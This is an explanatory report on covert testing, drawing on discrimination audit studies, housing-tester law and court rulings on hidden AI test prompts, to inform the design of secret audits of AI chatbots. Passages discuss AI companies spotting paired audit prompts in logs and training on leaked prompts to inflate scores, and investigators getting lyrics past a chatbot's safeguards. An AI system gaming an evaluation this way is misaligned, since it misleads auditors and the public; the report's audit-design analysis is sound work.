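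A company that knows what kinds of faults to look for still has to find them. If finding each fault costs $600 and fixing it costs $500, the $1,100 total exceeds the $1,000 expected penalty from the secret test, so the company will do neither. If the auditor told the company which faults it found, the company would save $600 on each one. This is a reason to disclose failures after a test, though it doesn't show that companies would then fix them.

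Finally, the company has to be able to afford the repairs. A startup may not have $500,000 for fixes even if they would save it $1 million in penalties, and some faults may have no reliable fix. An auditor can get some expensive faults fixed by announcing that it will test for them. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 faults cost $500 each to fix and 400 cost $3,000, with the original $10,000 penalty and no search costs. If all 100 tests are secret, the expected penalty is $1,000 per fault, so the company fixes only the 600 cheap ones. If the auditor instead announces tests for 50 of the expensive faults and draws the other 50 secretly from the remaining 950 faults, the expected penalty for each unannounced fault is about $526. The company then fixes all 600 cheap faults and the 50 announced ones. The auditor would have to know roughly what repairs cost, and companies would have a reason to exaggerate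 those costs.

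## How do discrimination testers combine secrecy with valid measurement?

Secrecy keeps a company from preparing for a test, but the test can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers who test employers and landlords for discrimination have worked on both secrecy and valid measurement for about 60 years. They hide a test while it runs, publish most of the details afterwards, and argue in print about what the results mean.

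### From actors to invented applicants

American activists were running covert tests for racial discrimination by the 1950s, according to *Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018). The first large published study came from Britain. In 1966 the research institute Political and Economic Planning doubted that employers would be candid with interviewers, so it sent professional actors to apply for jobs. A black applicant went first, then a white immigrant, then a white Englishman. In 30 of the tests, the employer responded favourably to the black applicant, the Englishman or both. The Englishman did better in 27 of these, and the black applicant in none. The study helped persuade Parliament to outlaw racial discrimination in jobs and housing in 1968.

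The institute targeted firms that immigrants had accused of discriminating, so the study's 90% rate of discrimination is not a good estimate for British employers in general. The British Academy's *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market* explains that a later review excluded the study for this reason.

In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke ran the first correspondence study, replacing the actors with letters from invented people. In 1977 the US federal housing department organised 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. The Urban Institute, a research group in Washington, sent pairs of live testers to employers in 1989 and 1990. Correspondence studies became the usual method in the 2000s, when job applications moved online.

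### One paired test, step by step

Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (2002), describe how a live test of an employer works. Researchers first choose two testers, for instance one white and one black, and match them on everything that should matter for the job. They train the two together so that both give equivalent answers about their schooling and experience. They also write two equivalent CVs, which the testers swap from one employer to the next in case one CV is slightly better.

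The testers then approach the employer separately, perhaps half an hour apart. If the white tester always went first, the employer might fill the job before the black tester arrived, which would look like discrimination. Some researchers therefore alternate the order, and others always send the minority tester first. Each tester fills in a detailed form straight after the interview, and a supervisor checks the forms before recording a result for the pair. The testers promptly turn down any offers.

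In a written test, the two letters can't be identical, because the employer would notice. Researchers match them on qualifications and experience, and alternate which letter goes with which applicant.

Jowell and Prescott-Clarke sent two letters in reply to each of 128 job advertisements. One letter was from a British-born white applicant, and the other was from an applicant of one of four other origins, with 32 advertisements for each origin.

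| Other applicant | Both invited | Only the white British applicant | Only the other applicant | Neither | Net rate, leaving out "neither" | Net rate, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 11 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 50% | 41% |
| West Indian | 22 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 11% | 9% |
| Cypriot | 21 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 12% | 9% |
| Australian | 26 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4% | 3% |

The estimate comes from the discordant pairs, in which the employer invited only one applicant. Employers sometimes choose between similar letters at random, so researchers subtract the pairs that favoured the minority applicant from those that favoured the white one. For Asian applicants, this gives 14 − 1 = 13. If employers had no preference, each of the 15 discordant pairs would be equally likely to favour either applicant, and the chance of at least 14 favouring the white applicant would be 16/2¹⁵, or about 1 in 2,000. With only five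 discordant pairs, at least four would favour the white applicant by chance almost one time in five, so the West Indian and Cypriot results prove little on their own.

The last two columns differ because researchers disagree about how to count employers who invite neither applicant. The Urban Institute counted these cases as equal treatment. Riach and Rich leave them out, because an employer who rejects both applicants for some other reason may never have considered race. In their example, employers prefer men to women by two to one but reject most 50-year-olds unseen. Net discrimination against women is 25% at any age if double rejections are left out. Counting them as equal treatment lowers it to 20% among 25-year-olds and 5% among 50-year-olds, though the preference for men is the same.

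An AI auditor would face this choice if it asked a chatbot for advice under two different names and the chatbot refused both times. If the auditor counted a pair of refusals as equal treatment, a company could improve its score by making the chatbot refuse more often.

### Lakisha, Jamal and 83,000 applications

The best-known correspondence study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers got two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one résumé chosen at random carried a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other carried a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

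Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. But 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Among the other 220, employers favoured the white applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46. The difference of 65, which measures net discrimination, was 30% of the advertisements with a callback and 5% of all advertisements.

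Bertrand and Mullainathan sent at most four résumés per advertisement, so they could measure discrimination across a labour market but could say little about any one employer. Kline, Rose and Walters wanted to compare companies in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Between October 2019 and April 2021 they sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that one biased manager couldn't determine a company's result. They planned to send four pairs of applications for each job, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair.

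Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black ones. The gap varied a lot between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 companies were discriminating against Black applicants and expected about one of those findings to be wrong.

Even with up to 1,000 applications per company, the estimates for individual companies were rough. For those 23 companies, the 95% margins of error on the gap ranged from about ±3 to ±5 percentage points, while the average gap across all companies was about 2 points. An AI auditor comparing how chatbots treat two groups of users may need similarly large samples, because it is also looking for a small difference between two rates.

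### From masked companies to public grades

Kline and colleagues at first kept the companies' names secret. Their 2022 paper lists the 23 companies by industry, with each one's estimated gap and whether it was a federal contractor. Iowa Public Radio's *Name Discrimination Study Finds Lakisha And Jamal Still Less Likely To Get* (2021) reported that the researchers had shared their findings with the Department of Labor but hadn't yet followed up with the companies.

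In April 2024, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named and graded 97 of the companies. This is probably the closest precedent for rating AI companies with hidden prompts. Kline told Michigan Public (*White-sounding names get called back for jobs more than Black ones*, 2024) that he wanted an objective check on companies' claims to value diversity. He also hoped the public would pay attention to the companies that did well, since others could copy them.

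To decide how many grades the data could support, Kline and colleagues treated each comparison between two companies as a bet. Ranking the pair correctly wins a quarter of a point, ranking it wrongly loses one point, and a tie scores nothing. If p is the probability that company A discriminates more than company B, giving A the worse grade earns 0.25p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. The pairwise rankings must also be consistent with one another across all 97 companies.

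Kline and colleagues sorted the companies into three grades. They expected only 3.9% of all pairs to be in the wrong order, but they kept that share low by giving most pairs the same grade. The grades accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between companies.

They then produced a second set of grades that took each company's industry into account. This set had four grades and captured 70% of the variation, with an expected 5.6% of pairs in the wrong order. The number of companies with the worst grade rose from two to nine. These grades are more informative, but a car dealer's grade depends partly on how other car dealers behave. A company might reasonably object to that, even if it makes the grades more accurate on average.

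WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs* (2024) reported that the two worst performers, AutoNation and Genuine Parts, had contacted white applicants 43% and 33% more often than Black ones. Kline and colleagues estimate an average gap of 24% for the two companies with the worst grade. The lower figure is probably more accurate because their method corrects for chance. Chance usually makes the companies at the bottom of a ranking look worse than they are, just as it usually makes the best of 27 chatbot versions look better than it is.

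Genuine Parts replied that it is always evaluating its practices, and AutoNation didn't comment. Kline and colleagues cautioned that the grades were not a legal assessment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law, told reporters that it couldn't base an investigation on an academic study.

The grades were also three years old when they came out. Large employers may change their hiring practices slowly enough for grades that old to be useful, but most chatbots would have been replaced by then.

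### Do matched applicants really match?

Riach and Rich recount that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman published the most influential criticisms of paired tests in 1993. They doubted that anyone could match two live people on everything an employer might notice. Heckman later added that teaching testers about discrimination before the fieldwork might have coached them to find it. A tester who expects to be rejected might unintentionally give a worse interview.

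Riach and Rich point out that the British sociologist Robin Ward made similar criticisms in 1969, and that British researchers were already using professional actors, who are trained to play a part consistently. Researchers can also check whether some pairs of testers find much more discrimination than others. In a series of European studies that did this, the choice of testers made no detectable difference.

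Written applications deal with both objections more thoroughly. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, so the same résumé sometimes had a white name and sometimes a Black one, and there was no tester who might interview badly because they expected to fail. But written applications can only measure who gets an interview, not who gets the job. They may not miss much discrimination as a result. In the European studies, which covered the whole hiring process, the first stage accounted for nearly 90% of net discrimination in every country except Germany, where it accounted for about two-thirds.

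Heckman and Siegelman raised another objection, which also applies to letters. Employers know a résumé leaves things out, and they may believe the missing qualities vary more in one group than another. Suppose an employer calls applicants whose total quality it expects to clear some bar, and the résumé puts the average applicant one unit below it. If the missing qualities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for white applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants, 15.9% of white applicants and 10.6% of Black applicants will clear the bar. The white callback rate is then 50% higher, which happens to be the gap Bertrand and Mullainathan found, even though the employer considers the two groups equally good on average. With a résumé one unit *above* the bar, the same beliefs would favour Black applicants, by 89% to 84%.

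In 2012, the economist David Neumark proposed a correction that requires a study to include both strong and weak résumés. If a better résumé raises an applicant's quality by the same amount in both groups, callbacks should respond more sharply in the group whose qualities missing from the résumé vary less. Researchers can use this difference to estimate how much those qualities vary and remove the effect. When Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, he still found discrimination against Black applicants.

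The raw figures suggest why. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. If Neumark's assumption is right, employers thought the qualities not shown on a résumé varied more among Black applicants, which should have helped those with weak prospects. But employers may instead have paid less attention to the rest of a résumé after seeing a Black name. In that case the assumption is wrong, though the employers were still discriminating.

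The dispute matters less if the aim is to enforce the law. Kline and colleagues note that American law forbids treating applicants differently because of race, whatever the employer believes about the groups. Similarly, an auditor can measure whether a chatbot gives worse advice to users with Black names without knowing why it does.

### Do the names signal only race?

A name can also suggest how rich or educated someone's parents were, so employers may have been reacting to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the callback rate for each first name with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship. They also gave some applicants addresses in wealthier neighbourhoods. This helped Black applicants no more than white ones, though it should have helped them more if employers had been treating Black names as a sign of poverty.

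Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex and found no statistically significant differences in contact rates between names within a group. Each name appeared on about 1,100 applications, so its contact rate had a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, and the study could have missed small effects of the social class a name suggests. But if class explained most of the racial gap, contact rates within each group would probably have differed more clearly.

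Many Black Americans don't have distinctively Black names, so neither study measured how employers treat the average Black applicant. Bertrand and Mullainathan also dropped names such as Jerome and Maurice, which are much more common among Black Americans but which many people they surveyed in Chicago didn't recognise as Black. An AI auditor that uses names to signal race would have to check which race the chatbot associates with each name, because its associations may differ from people's.

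### Could employers notice the pairs?

Matching makes applications more alike and therefore easier to spot. Kline and colleagues sent each employer's pairs one or two days apart. No two applicants to the same company had the same name, email address or phone number. Their software also varied résumé layouts, work histories and answers to personality tests.

The researchers took the overall contact rate of 24%, about three times the rate in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, as a sign that employers found the applicants believable. This is fairly weak evidence, because the two studies covered different jobs and many companies were hiring urgently in early 2021. If some employers did notice that applicants were fake, they probably ignored all the applications they suspected, which would have made them look fairer than they were.

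Researchers can avoid the problem by sending each employer only one application, with the trait chosen at random. Gaddis notes that some studies have used this unpaired design to reduce suspicion, though pairing can have statistical advantages. Suppose that, out of every 100 employers, 15 would invite both applicants, 15 only the white applicant, 5 only the Black applicant and 65 neither. The true invitation rates are then 30% for the white applicant and 20% for the Black applicant, a gap of 10 percentage points.

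| Design | Employers | Applications | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.7 points |
| Unpaired | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3.8 points |
| Unpaired | 3,900 | 3,900 | 2.7 points |

The unpaired design needs almost four times as many employers for the same precision, because it can't cancel out the differences between employers. That is a serious drawback for a researcher who has already applied for most of the suitable jobs in a city.

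### Deceiving people without their consent

A covert test deceives people who never agreed to take part. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, companies called, emailed or texted invented applicants about 20,000 times. This wasted some recruiters' time, and some real applicants may have waited longer for a call or missed out on one. The companies hadn't agreed to the test either, and 97 of them later had their results published under their names.

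The main defence of the deception is that asking for consent would ruin the test. It is easier to justify if the burden on each person is small and the results are reliable enough. To limit that burden, Riach and Rich recommend declining invitations promptly. Bertrand and Mullainathan based their résumés on those of real job seekers. To protect the owners, they removed the names, used only résumés at least six months old, and moved the details to another city. The ethics are still far from settled, and in J-PAL's *Documenting systemic patterns of employment discrimination in the United States*, Kline and colleagues named ethical guidelines as part of the main challenge for future experiments of this kind.

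These objections are weaker for most AI tests, because software reads the prompts and no real applicant misses out on a job interview. But if a company's staff review conversations about self-harm, an auditor's invented emergencies could take their attention from real ones. The auditor could reduce this risk by spreading out its urgent prompts.

### What testers publish afterwards

During fieldwork, testers don't reveal that a test is under way or which applicants are invented. Afterwards, they can publish almost everything. Riach and Rich want researchers to release their standard letters, their procedures and the number of pairs with each outcome, broken down by occupation and by pair of testers. Readers who disagree about how to count pairs in which both applicants were rejected can then calculate the discrimination rate for themselves.

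The journal posted the data for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* with the article. About 15 years later, Kline and Walters reanalysed those data and found that the bias was concentrated in particular jobs. That finding led them to design the larger experiment. Their 2022 paper includes every name they used and some sample résumés. Kline and colleagues released the data and code for the report card in May 2024.

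Other researchers can also repeat a test with new applications. In *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?*, Quillian, Heath and colleagues combined 97 field experiments from nine countries, with more than 200,000 applications. *Racial discrimination in Britain, 1969-2017* reviewed the British studies and found a persistent pattern of modest discrimination against white minorities and much greater discrimination against applicants of Caribbean or South Asian origin. Agreement between separate studies is stronger evidence than a reanalysis of one study's data, because any flaw in the original applications would also affect the reanalysis.

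The test names remained usable after publication. Kline and colleagues started with the names that Bertrand and Mullainathan had published in 2004 and added others. If employers had learned to recognise the old names as a test, contact rates for old and new names should have differed, but the researchers found no significant differences. An employer who treated every applicant named Lakisha as a possible tester would also have had to treat real applicants with that name well.

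### What carries over to AI prompts

Parts of discrimination testing work better on chatbots than on employers. An auditor can change only the name in a prompt and send each version many times to average out randomness in the responses. No tester has to play a role, though whoever grades the responses shouldn't know which name was in the prompt. The auditor can also include both easy and hard cases, as Neumark's correction requires, since a chatbot may treat two groups alike in one kind of case and differently in the other.

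Reusing published material is much riskier for AI auditors than for discrimination testers. Managers rarely study old job applications to prepare for the next test, even if their company keeps the fake ones on file. Kline and colleagues also spread their applications to each company over as many as 125 workplaces, where different people usually read them. An AI company receives all of an auditor's prompts in one place and can train its next model on them.

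Pairs are also much easier to find in a company's logs than in a manager's inbox. A simple program could pick out prompts that are identical except for a name, even if the auditor sent them weeks apart from different accounts. The auditor could instead use an unpaired design, writing many different scenarios and giving each one a randomly chosen name. If the pass rates resembled the callback rates in the example above, the auditor would need about 3,900 scenarios rather than 1,000. The larger set would be expensive if clinicians had to check each scenario, but cheap if software could write them.

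## What has the law let covert testers keep secret?

Academic researchers can decide when to reveal which job applicants they invented. A fair housing group that sues a landlord has less choice, because the landlord is entitled to see much of the evidence against him. For decades, American judges have decided what such testers may keep secret, from whom, and for how long. Since 2024, lawyers who test chatbots have raised similar questions in court about their prompts.

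### Is covert testing legal?

In 1965 Wisconsin banned housing discrimination and, in the same law, banned testing for it. According to Shelterforce's *Press 'Record' To Catch Fair Housing Violators* (2022), the state's real estate industry backed the testing ban because the ban would make the rest of the law almost impossible to enforce. The US Justice Department challenged the ban, and in 1975 a federal court struck it down for conflicting with the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 federal law against housing discrimination.

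Testers could still have trouble suing. Federal courts hear suits only from people who have suffered an injury of their own, a requirement called standing, and a tester doesn't want the flat. Sylvia Coleman, a black tester, repeatedly asked a company near Richmond, Virginia, about flats. The company told her it had none, but told white testers it did. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, so the lie itself injured Coleman. The white tester who sued with her had been told the truth and so lacked standing on that ground.

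This reasoning depends on the wording of one statute, and courts have disagreed about testers who apply for jobs. In 1994 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., stopped two black testers from suing an employment agency, partly because they hadn't shown that the agency was likely to turn them away again. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Chicago let two other testers sue under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, but not under an older law on contracts.

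The Supreme Court left the matter unresolved in Acheson Hotels v. Laufer (2023). Deborah Laufer had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites gave too little information about access for disabled guests, though she had no plans to stay at them. She dropped her claims after a court disciplined one of her lawyers. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot, since there was no longer a live dispute, without deciding whether she had standing.

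Courts decide separately whether an organisation can sue. In Havens, the Court also let the fair housing group behind the tests sue, because the landlord's lies had interfered with its counselling of people looking for homes. In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), medical associations opposed to abortion argued that spending money to oppose the government's rules on an abortion drug gave them standing to sue. The Court replied that an organisation can't gain standing that way, and it described Havens as an unusual case.

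A fair housing group that counsels tenants can probably still sue. An AI auditor that only runs tests would have a harder time establishing standing, which it needs to sue but not to publish a rating.

### Secret recordings and website terms

As of 2022, 11 states banned recording a face-to-face conversation without everyone's consent, according to Shelterforce. The article's writer had coordinated more than 12,000 tests in over 20 states and always used recorders when the aim was to enforce the law. In a 2010 investigation in Queens, New York, a building superintendent told black testers he had no flats but showed flats to white testers. When the defendants asked the court to drop the superintendent's wife from the case, the judge went through the recordings.

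An auditor who types prompts into a chatbot gets a transcript automatically, so these laws rarely hinder it. The auditor is more likely to break the company's terms of use, for example by opening accounts under invented names. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), two computer scientists wanted to post fake jobs and fake profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. A federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under that law, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021), a case about a police officer who misused a database.

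A company can still close a tester's accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site and published critical reports about it. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Even a suit that fails can be expensive for a small charity to defend.

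### What a landlord learns before a lawsuit

People who suspect housing discrimination can complain to the federal housing department, HUD, instead of suing. In guidance that the Fair Housing Institute's *Fair Housing Testers* dates to April 2003, HUD set out who could see the evidence when a complaint relied on covert tests. In *Treatment of Testing Evidence in Fair Housing Complaint Investigations*, Peoples told staff not to require testers' names in a complaint, because a tester whose identity becomes public may be unable to test again.

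HUD's investigators later interviewed every tester but kept the names out of the final report. While a case was open, they could discuss the test evidence with the landlord, for example to resolve a contradiction in his account, but they couldn't show it to him. The report also left out the testing group's methods, including how the group chose which landlords to test, what kind of test it ran and how it trained its testers.

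HUD saw far more than the landlord. Peoples required testing groups to hand over all tests related to a complaint, whatever their results, so a group couldn't report two visits that went badly and omit eight that went well. A second auditor could likewise require all the tests related to an AI rating without showing the company any of the prompts.

Truong and colleagues advise publishing a test's design and hiding its prompts. Under the memo, HUD did nearly the opposite. It hid the design but could eventually release test reports with the names removed. The difference makes sense because testers ask landlords ordinary questions, and a fair housing group mainly needs to protect its testers and its choice of targets.

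### Must testers show their evidence before the landlord testifies?

In Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. Ditta, a fair housing group secretly recorded a landlord, Gerald Ditta, and sent him testers who posed as tenants, then sued him for race and sex discrimination. The group refused to give Ditta the recordings until he had answered its written questions and testified under oath before trial, because it feared he would tailor his account to the recordings.

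Magistrate Judge Joseph Wilkinson rejected this plan in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons on Motions* (2013). Under the federal rules, people in a lawsuit can get their own earlier statements by asking for them. A judge can excuse the other side from complying only for a good reason backed by specific facts. The group offered no evidence about Ditta himself and no research showing that witnesses are more truthful when they haven't seen the recordings. Wilkinson expected Ditta's testimony to be clearer if he could explain what was on the recordings. He ordered the group to produce them by November 1 and Ditta to answer the questions by November 8, and allowed no testimony before November 15.

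Other judges have allowed a delay. Wilkinson acknowledged that the appeals court above his had allowed "some latitude" in the order of disclosure, though it had still called a failure to hand over such statements an error. In Snead v. American Export-Isbrandtsen Lines (1973), a federal judge in Pennsylvania let a company question a man who was suing it over an injury before it showed him secret film of his activities, but the man was entitled to see the film before trial. The two judges disagreed only about timing within the lawsuit, and neither would have let one side surprise the other with undisclosed evidence at trial.

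Ditta had a stronger case for seeing the recordings than an AI company has for seeing hidden test prompts. He might have changed his explanation after hearing them, but he couldn't change what he had said on them. An AI company can't change its chatbot's old responses either, but it can train its next model on the prompts. An auditor who wanted to delay disclosure would also have better evidence than the fair housing group had, because researchers have measured how much training on a test can raise a model's score.

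The company does have a fairly strong claim to its own chatbot's responses, which are the closest equivalent to Ditta's recorded words. But a response often reveals the prompt the auditor wants to withhold. If a reply begins by sympathising with a user who has just lost a job and stopped taking medication, the company can infer most of the prompt.

### Disclosure under restrictions

Judges can also order testers to disclose evidence and limit what the other side does with it. In Davis v. Moon-Johnson Living Trust, the Housing Rights Center, a Los Angeles group, argued that publicity about its testers and techniques would put its current and future tests at risk. It said it would have to keep finding new testers and inventing new methods, which it could hardly afford. Both sides agreed on terms, and the judge approved them with changes in a *Protective Order* (U.S. District Court for the Central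 District of California, 2011).

The landlord's side could use the confidential material only for that lawsuit. Its lawyers had to keep a list of everyone they showed it to, and outside experts had to sign an agreement before they could read it. Everyone had to return the material within 90 days of the end of the case. The order didn't apply at trial, where the testers might have had to appear in public.

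A similar agreement followed in United States v. Loecher, a case about a Colorado landlord. The *Joint Stipulated Protective Order Governing the Use of Confidential Information* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2016) let the defendants learn the testers' identities but required them to return or destroy the documents within 60 days of the end of the case. Either side could challenge a claim of confidentiality, and the side that wanted secrecy then had to justify it. Filings that revealed the identities had to be sealed, with a redacted copy for the public where possible.

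Both sides had agreed to these orders, so they are limited evidence of what a judge would impose on an unwilling landlord. But the Davis order cites an earlier Pennsylvania case, Shammouh v. Karp (1996), in which the court found good cause to keep testers' identities and techniques confidential.

Neither order kept the information from the landlords altogether. That matters less in housing than it would in AI. A landlord who remembers one tester's name can still be caught by another tester, but engineers who remember an auditor's prompts can imitate them in training data. An AI auditor would want a stricter order that let only the company's outside lawyers and independent experts see the prompts.

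### Federal money for testing

The Housing Rights Center's argument about cost applies to many fair housing groups, and their main federal programme is in trouble. Through this programme, HUD gives private enforcement grants that pay for investigations, including covert tests. *Memorandum of Decision* (Joun, 2026) cites the plaintiffs' figure that these grants have averaged 62% of the programme's annual budget. One plaintiff, the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center, has eight full-time staff and gets about half of its $800,000 budget from such a grant.

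HUD used to award fair housing groups more than 100 grants a year, typically of $75,000 to $425,000, according to lawyers for several of the groups. In July 2026 it announced that none of its 2025 money would go to private enforcement. It planned to spend $46 million of the $56 million available on five grants, including one of $25 million to a law school, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*. HUD called the changes a modernisation that would broaden participation. On August 26, Joun, a federal judge in Massachusetts, blocked the plan after finding that HUD hadn't properly explained the changes.

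The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), the other plaintiff, said the order required HUD to distribute the money as it had the year before. But the order was temporary and due to expire in September, according to JURIST's *Federal judge grants TRO against Department of Housing and Urban Development's halt* (2026). CRE Daily's *Judge Orders HUD to Restore $56M Fair Housing Grants* noted that the order also left open the dispute over HUD's plans for its 2026 money. A year earlier, another judge had ordered HUD to commit its 2024 money before it lapsed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Department of Housing and Urban Development*.

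The Justice Department runs its own tests, partly with employees who volunteer as testers. According to the department's *Fair Housing Testing Program*, the tests have produced evidence for 111 cases since 1992 and led to more than $15.3 million in damages and penalties. The division that runs them lost about 75% of its lawyers between January 2025 and spring 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Federal Agencies Abandon Civil Rights Duties* (2026). The law still allows covert testing, but there may be much less of it.

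### Can lawyers keep their test prompts secret?

The first important ruling on AI test prompts came in Tremblay v. OpenAI, in which authors accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarise the books and attached the results to the complaint. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted every prompt and response, including those that didn't support the authors' case.

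In June 2024, a magistrate judge agreed with OpenAI because, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), he thought the company couldn't replicate the tests without the exact prompts and account settings. Scientists also complain that they can't replicate hidden AI tests.

In August 2024 District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him. American law protects "work product", the material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The other side can sometimes get factual work product if it badly needs it and has no reasonable substitute, but work product that reveals a lawyer's opinions gets almost complete protection, as Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) explains. Martínez-Olguín put the prompts in the second category, considering them "queries crafted by counsel" that revealed the lawyers' thinking, as eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts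 and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) recounts. The authors had given up protection only for the prompts they used in their complaint, according to McGuireWoods (2024).

OpenAI's servers had presumably already received all of these prompts, so in practice the ruling kept OpenAI from learning which of its users' messages had come from the authors' lawyers and which of the lawyers' attempts had failed.

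### Numerators and denominators

Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics got similar protection at first in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). They had handed over nearly 5,000 pairs of prompts and responses that they relied on. Anthropic wanted the rest, arguing that the successful prompts would mean little if each had taken hundreds of failed attempts. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed *Tremblay* and refused the request, but she left Anthropic free to make narrower ones later.

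Anthropic did so, and that autumn van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose some totals, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic that it should be allowed* (2025). For one set of 15,000 pairs, the publishers had to count their own prompts and report how many had produced lyrics and how many had triggered Claude's safeguards or otherwise failed.

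In December 2025 she went further, granting in part Anthropic's requests for prompts and outputs. The publishers planned to have investigators testify that prompts anyone could write still got lyrics out of Claude after Anthropic had added safeguards. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), she reasoned that Anthropic couldn't properly question these witnesses unless it could compare the prompts that worked with those that didn't, and check whether an ordinary user would write them.

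Van Keulen therefore ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt that investigators and client witnesses had submitted since the lawsuit began, along with the responses. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) reports that the order covered prompts that lawyers had drafted and passed to the investigators, but not prompts that only the lawyers had used. Prompts from before the lawsuit also stayed secret, because the publishers meant to use their earlier investigation for a different purpose, but they had to give totals for those prompts too. If the publishers were "supplying the numerator", she wrote, Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator".

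An AI auditor could disclose how many prompts it sent without revealing any of them. Suppose the self-harm auditor announces that Cedar failed 220 times. If it sent 1,000 prompts, Cedar failed 22% of them, but if it sent 20,000, the rate is 1.1%. The auditor can tell Cedar's maker and the public the total without making next year's test easier to prepare for.

Van Keulen also made Anthropic hand over 5 million randomly chosen pairs of prompts and responses from Claude's records. The two sides had agreed to assume that 0.006% of all pairs would be relevant, or about 300 in the sample. The 95% margin of error on that count is about 1.96/√300, or 11.3% of the estimate, which is the figure in her order. Such a sample helps show how often something happens in ordinary use, which investigators' prompts can't do, however many succeed.

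### When the tester is an expert witness

Expert witnesses have less protection than lawyers. In May 2026, in Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group to produce the prompts its expert had used. Dechert thought this was the first federal ruling of its kind. The expert had used an AI model to sort through Shell's documents, not to test the model. But Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* says the other side needs to see an expert's methods to judge whether the conclusions are reliable, and that reason could apply to an auditor as well. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026), the district court put the ruling on hold while it considered an objection, so the ruling may not last.

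Testers can also lose protection through their choice of software. In *Memorandum*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read a criminal defendant's conversations with a chatbot about his case. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* explains that the defendant had used a consumer version of Claude on his own initiative, under a privacy policy that let Anthropic train on his conversations and disclose them to regulators. On the same day, a court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT conversations of a woman who was representing herself in a civil case. An auditor who drafts confidential prompts with a consumer chatbot might face the same argument for disclosure, though neither case involved testing a chatbot.

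### Questions that the tester wants to reuse

The music publishers suing Anthropic don't need to reuse their test prompts, so they lose little if the company reads them after the case. Detroit Edison v. NLRB (1979) is closer to an AI auditor's problem because it concerned a test that its owner wanted to reuse.

Detroit Edison, an electricity company, gave aptitude tests to employees who applied for a better job at one of its power plants. None of the ten applicants from the union's bargaining unit scored high enough. The union challenged the result and asked for the questions, the answer sheets and the scores. The company handed over studies of how well the tests predicted job performance, and offered to show the questions to a psychologist the union chose.

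The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, ordered the company to give the questions directly to the union, which would have to keep them from employees who might take the tests. The Supreme Court overturned that order. It doubted that anybody could effectively punish the union for breaking the conditions and noted that even an accidental leak could ruin the tests.

Detroit Edison's offer fits Truong and colleagues' advice for AI and adds an independent check for mistakes, because the psychologist could have told the union whether a question was unfair without revealing the answers. But Detroit Edison was a powerful employer protecting its test from its workers. A small charity rating a large AI company is in a weaker position and may have even less power to punish a leak.

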